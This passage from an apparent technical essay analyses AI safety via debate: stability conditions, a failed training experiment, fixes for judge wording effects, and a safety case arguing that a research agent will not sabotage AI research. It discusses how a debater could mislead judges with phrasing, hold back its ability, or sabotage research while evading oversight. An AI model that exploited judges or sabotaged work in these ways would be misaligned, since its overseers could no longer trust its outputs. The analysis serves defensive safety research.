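where ε/ρ^(d+1) bounds both the error term in soundness and how far training falls short of an exact equilibrium. With ε = 1 per cent, up to 2 per cent of questions can be unstable and the prover still answers at least 95 per cent correctly. To support that limit with 95 per cent confidence, an experimenter would need 149 complete trees without a violation, compared with about 76,700 for the published result.

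This makes the prover's ability to recognise unstable arguments important. When a fixed rule combines the answers, the prover can calculate ρ from the answers it knows, but when a judge combines them, the prover has to predict how the judge would react to errors. A wrong prediction brings back the large losses.

### When training fails

A debate can also go wrong even when every assumption about the judge and the arguments holds. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on a version of prover-estimator debate, using questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Larger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged each leaf by majority vote over several checks.

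Neither debater clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover remained almost identical to the model it started from. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the eight-billion-parameter run lasted only 120 training steps. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level.

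Guan and Hou say their results don't refute the framework, and attribute the failures to a mismatch between its incentives and what the training method can learn. They describe the failures as structural and not a product of scale, but they also list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

Guan and Hou's check doesn't test ρ-stability either. They judged whether splits were stable by looking at whether subclaims stayed relevant to the claim above them. An irrelevant subclaim is a serious fault, because correct answers below it don't establish the claim above, but it is a different fault from instability. A ten-step trace in which every subclaim is relevant would pass their check and still have ρ = 10.

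However, the estimates near 0.5 are informative because, under the published payoff rules, a prover facing such an estimator could decline every bet until the last round and then gain 0.5 from any leaf whose answer it knew. A prover that keeps losing to this estimator either doesn't know the answers or hasn't learned to use them. The comparison is only approximate, because Guan and Hou used different rewards and their estimator learned from a calibration score. But it suggests that the prover loses because of its knowledge or training, neither of which depends on how stable the arguments are.

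A scripted prover could separate these causes. Researchers would choose problems for which they know the answer to every subclaim, program a prover to play the proof's honest strategy, and train only the estimator against it. Buhl and colleagues propose something similar, continuing to train the estimator while the prover stays fixed, to find out whether a prover has been holding back. The results would narrow down the fault:

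- If the scripted prover earns its guaranteed reward and a trained prover doesn't, the fault lies in training or in what the trained prover knows.
- If the scripted prover falls short, but recovers when researchers replace the judge's answers with the correct ones, leaf errors are responsible.
- If it falls short even with correct leaf answers, the splits are unstable or the combining rule is wrong.

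A weak estimator might never find the damaging pattern of errors, so researchers should also give the estimator the worst pattern from the linear program. In the five-subclaim example, that pattern alone shows that ρ is set incorrectly.

### Repairing the wording and the evidence

Standard forms would give the prover less control over wording. Guan and Hou propose a small set of templates for leaves that a program can check, and a restricted list of claim types, such as quoting evidence or stating that one passage contradicts another. They intend these to reduce noise in the rewards and stop subclaims from drifting, but templates would also limit persuasive phrasing. For the library version, the prover might fill in only the package, the server, the version number and the file that records it. It could still mislead by choosing the wrong file, and some true claims wouldn't fit any template.

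Averaging over rewordings allows the prover more freedom. Someone other than the prover would paraphrase each leaf, and the judge would rule on several versions. In the earlier example of a false leaf with 20 wordings, the judge accepted the most misleading one 30 per cent of the time. A majority of five independent verdicts, each on a wording drawn at random, would accept the leaf 0.014 per cent of the time.

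The repair depends on most wordings not misleading the judge. If 60 per cent of wordings mislead it every time, the majority of five verdicts is wrong 68 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a single verdict. The paraphraser may also change the meaning or preserve a misleading tone.

More evidence helps when it widens the margin of a vote. Suppose five of nine studies support a claim, so that losing one would overturn it and ρ is 5. If the prover finds four more supporting studies, nine of 13 support the claim, three would have to fail, and ρ drops to 3. In prover-estimator debate, the bound on the estimator's circuit size still rises overall. With three levels, the lower ρ reduces the bound about 60-fold, but the four extra subclaims increase it almost 6,000-fold. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* also stresses that the judge's answers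 can't reveal a hidden flaw shared by the new studies. If there is one, the vote becomes more stable without becoming more reliable.

For arguments that do depend on every step, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, where a program can check them, and debate only the rest. If a program verifies eight steps of a ten-step conjunction, those eight no longer depend on the estimator, and ρ falls from 10 to 2.

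### A protocol that checks stability as it goes

The protocol of Li and colleagues also needs ρ in advance, but handles a bad choice better. In the example with five subclaims and ρ = 2, the second debater calculates a fractional block sensitivity of 5 from the first debater's stated answers, and the first debater loses at once, before the judge has to answer anything. An honest debater still loses with a true claim, but everyone can see why without having to infer the problem from a small change in average payoffs.

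Raising the limit also takes less computation. At ρ = 5, a false answer to the main claim loses each run with probability at least 1/5, so 21 runs are enough to catch it 99 per cent of the time. The second debater needs only the structure of the argument, not an estimate of each subclaim, so this protocol avoids the computation that grew 256-fold in prover-estimator debate.

The published protocol uses one limit on ρ for every level, but its proof multiplies the chances of catching an error level by level, so each level could have its own limit. If the top of a tree is a five-part conjunction and the two levels below have ρ = 2, a single limit of 5 guarantees a catch rate of 1/125. Separate limits guarantee 1/20, which reduces the number of runs needed for 99 per cent confidence from 574 to 90.

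Li and colleagues also prove a stronger guarantee. It holds for each question separately, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The newer protocol should therefore be easier to train, though Li and colleagues don't test this.

The protocol doesn't protect against wording effects. In the safety method example, the first debater could claim that eight of ten experiments support the method. The stability check passes, and the second debater has a 3/8 chance of picking one of the three false subclaims, but the judge then accepts that subclaim. The protocol also assumes a combining rule that everyone has agreed on, so it can't correct for a judge who combines evidence badly.

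Even random leaf errors become a problem when a single loss is enough to reject an answer. If the judge wrongly rejects 1 per cent of true leaves, an honest debater has a 95 per cent chance of losing at least one of the 293 runs needed at ρ = 4 and three levels. The designer would have to count losses instead of rejecting an answer after one. If the judge also wrongly accepts 1 per cent of false leaves, an honest debater loses 1 per cent of runs and a dishonest one at least 2.5 per cent. Telling these rates apart with a 5 per cent chance of error in each direction takes roughly 760 runs, provided the judge's errors are independent.

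### What a debate-based safety case would lose

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one to show that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company won't sabotage that research. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a paper, and starts afresh. Its developers train it by debate and keep training it while it works.

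Buhl and colleagues argue that training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, that good play makes it right nearly all the time, that continued training keeps it that accurate, and that the remaining errors are too few to cause serious harm. To support the second claim, they compare the agent with the full computation, in which debaters expand every argument and a judge rules on each. They claim that the agent's answers match those of a slightly perturbed version of this computation, and that on most tasks every such version gives the correct answer.

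| What failed | Claim that loses support | What the developers might notice |
|---|---|---|
| ρ set too low | The agent's answers match the full computation | Low average payoffs for the prover |
| Leaf answers that depend on wording | The judge has little systematic error | Possibly nothing |
| Some arguments only | Debate can handle most of the agent's tasks | Low payoffs on certain kinds of question |
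| Training | The agent plays the game well | Rewards that don't improve, or an estimator that is easy to exploit |

Buhl and colleagues left the evidence for stability blank in their safety case. They consider this gap tolerable for safety because the protocol, as they describe it, returns no answer to unstable questions. The protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2026 has no such option, so the safety case would need an explicit rule for discarding answers. It already has one for finished papers. The developers debate each paper n times and use it only if it passes every time. If a similar rule covered the agent's other answers, a ρ that is too low would make the agent less useful but not more dangerous.

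Leaf answers that depend on wording would damage more of the argument. The case relies on a simulated judge, so it needs people to have little systematic error and the simulation to add little of its own. Existing rewording experiments with model judges provide evidence mainly about the simulation. Even a perfect simulation would inherit people's biases. Buhl and colleagues expect fewer of these in AI research than elsewhere, but the bias Irving warned about, optimism about new safety schemes, occurs in that field.

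The later safeguards use the same judge, so continued training would reward a misleading phrase again rather than correct it. If each debate had an independent 10 per cent chance of passing a false paper, the chance of ten debates all passing it would be one in ten billion, but a paper whose wording reliably misleads the judge would pass all ten. The limit on harm also relies on errors being independent. Suppose sabotage takes five bad actions out of 100 and the agent errs 1 per cent of the time. Independent errors would reach five in only about 0.3 per cent of runs, but an agent that has learned a misleading phrase can use it at any time.

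If only some arguments fail, the developers may be able to keep the safety case and narrow the agent's work. They could exclude the kinds of task on which stable arguments are rare, or count those tasks towards the error rate the case allows. If the failures are concentrated in long chains of code or mathematics, the developers might be able to restore some of that work by using machine-checked proofs. Nobody yet knows how much they would have to exclude. In a forum version of the safety case, UK AISI leaves it to experiments to determine whether stability is a real problem and whether training reliably reaches equilibrium.
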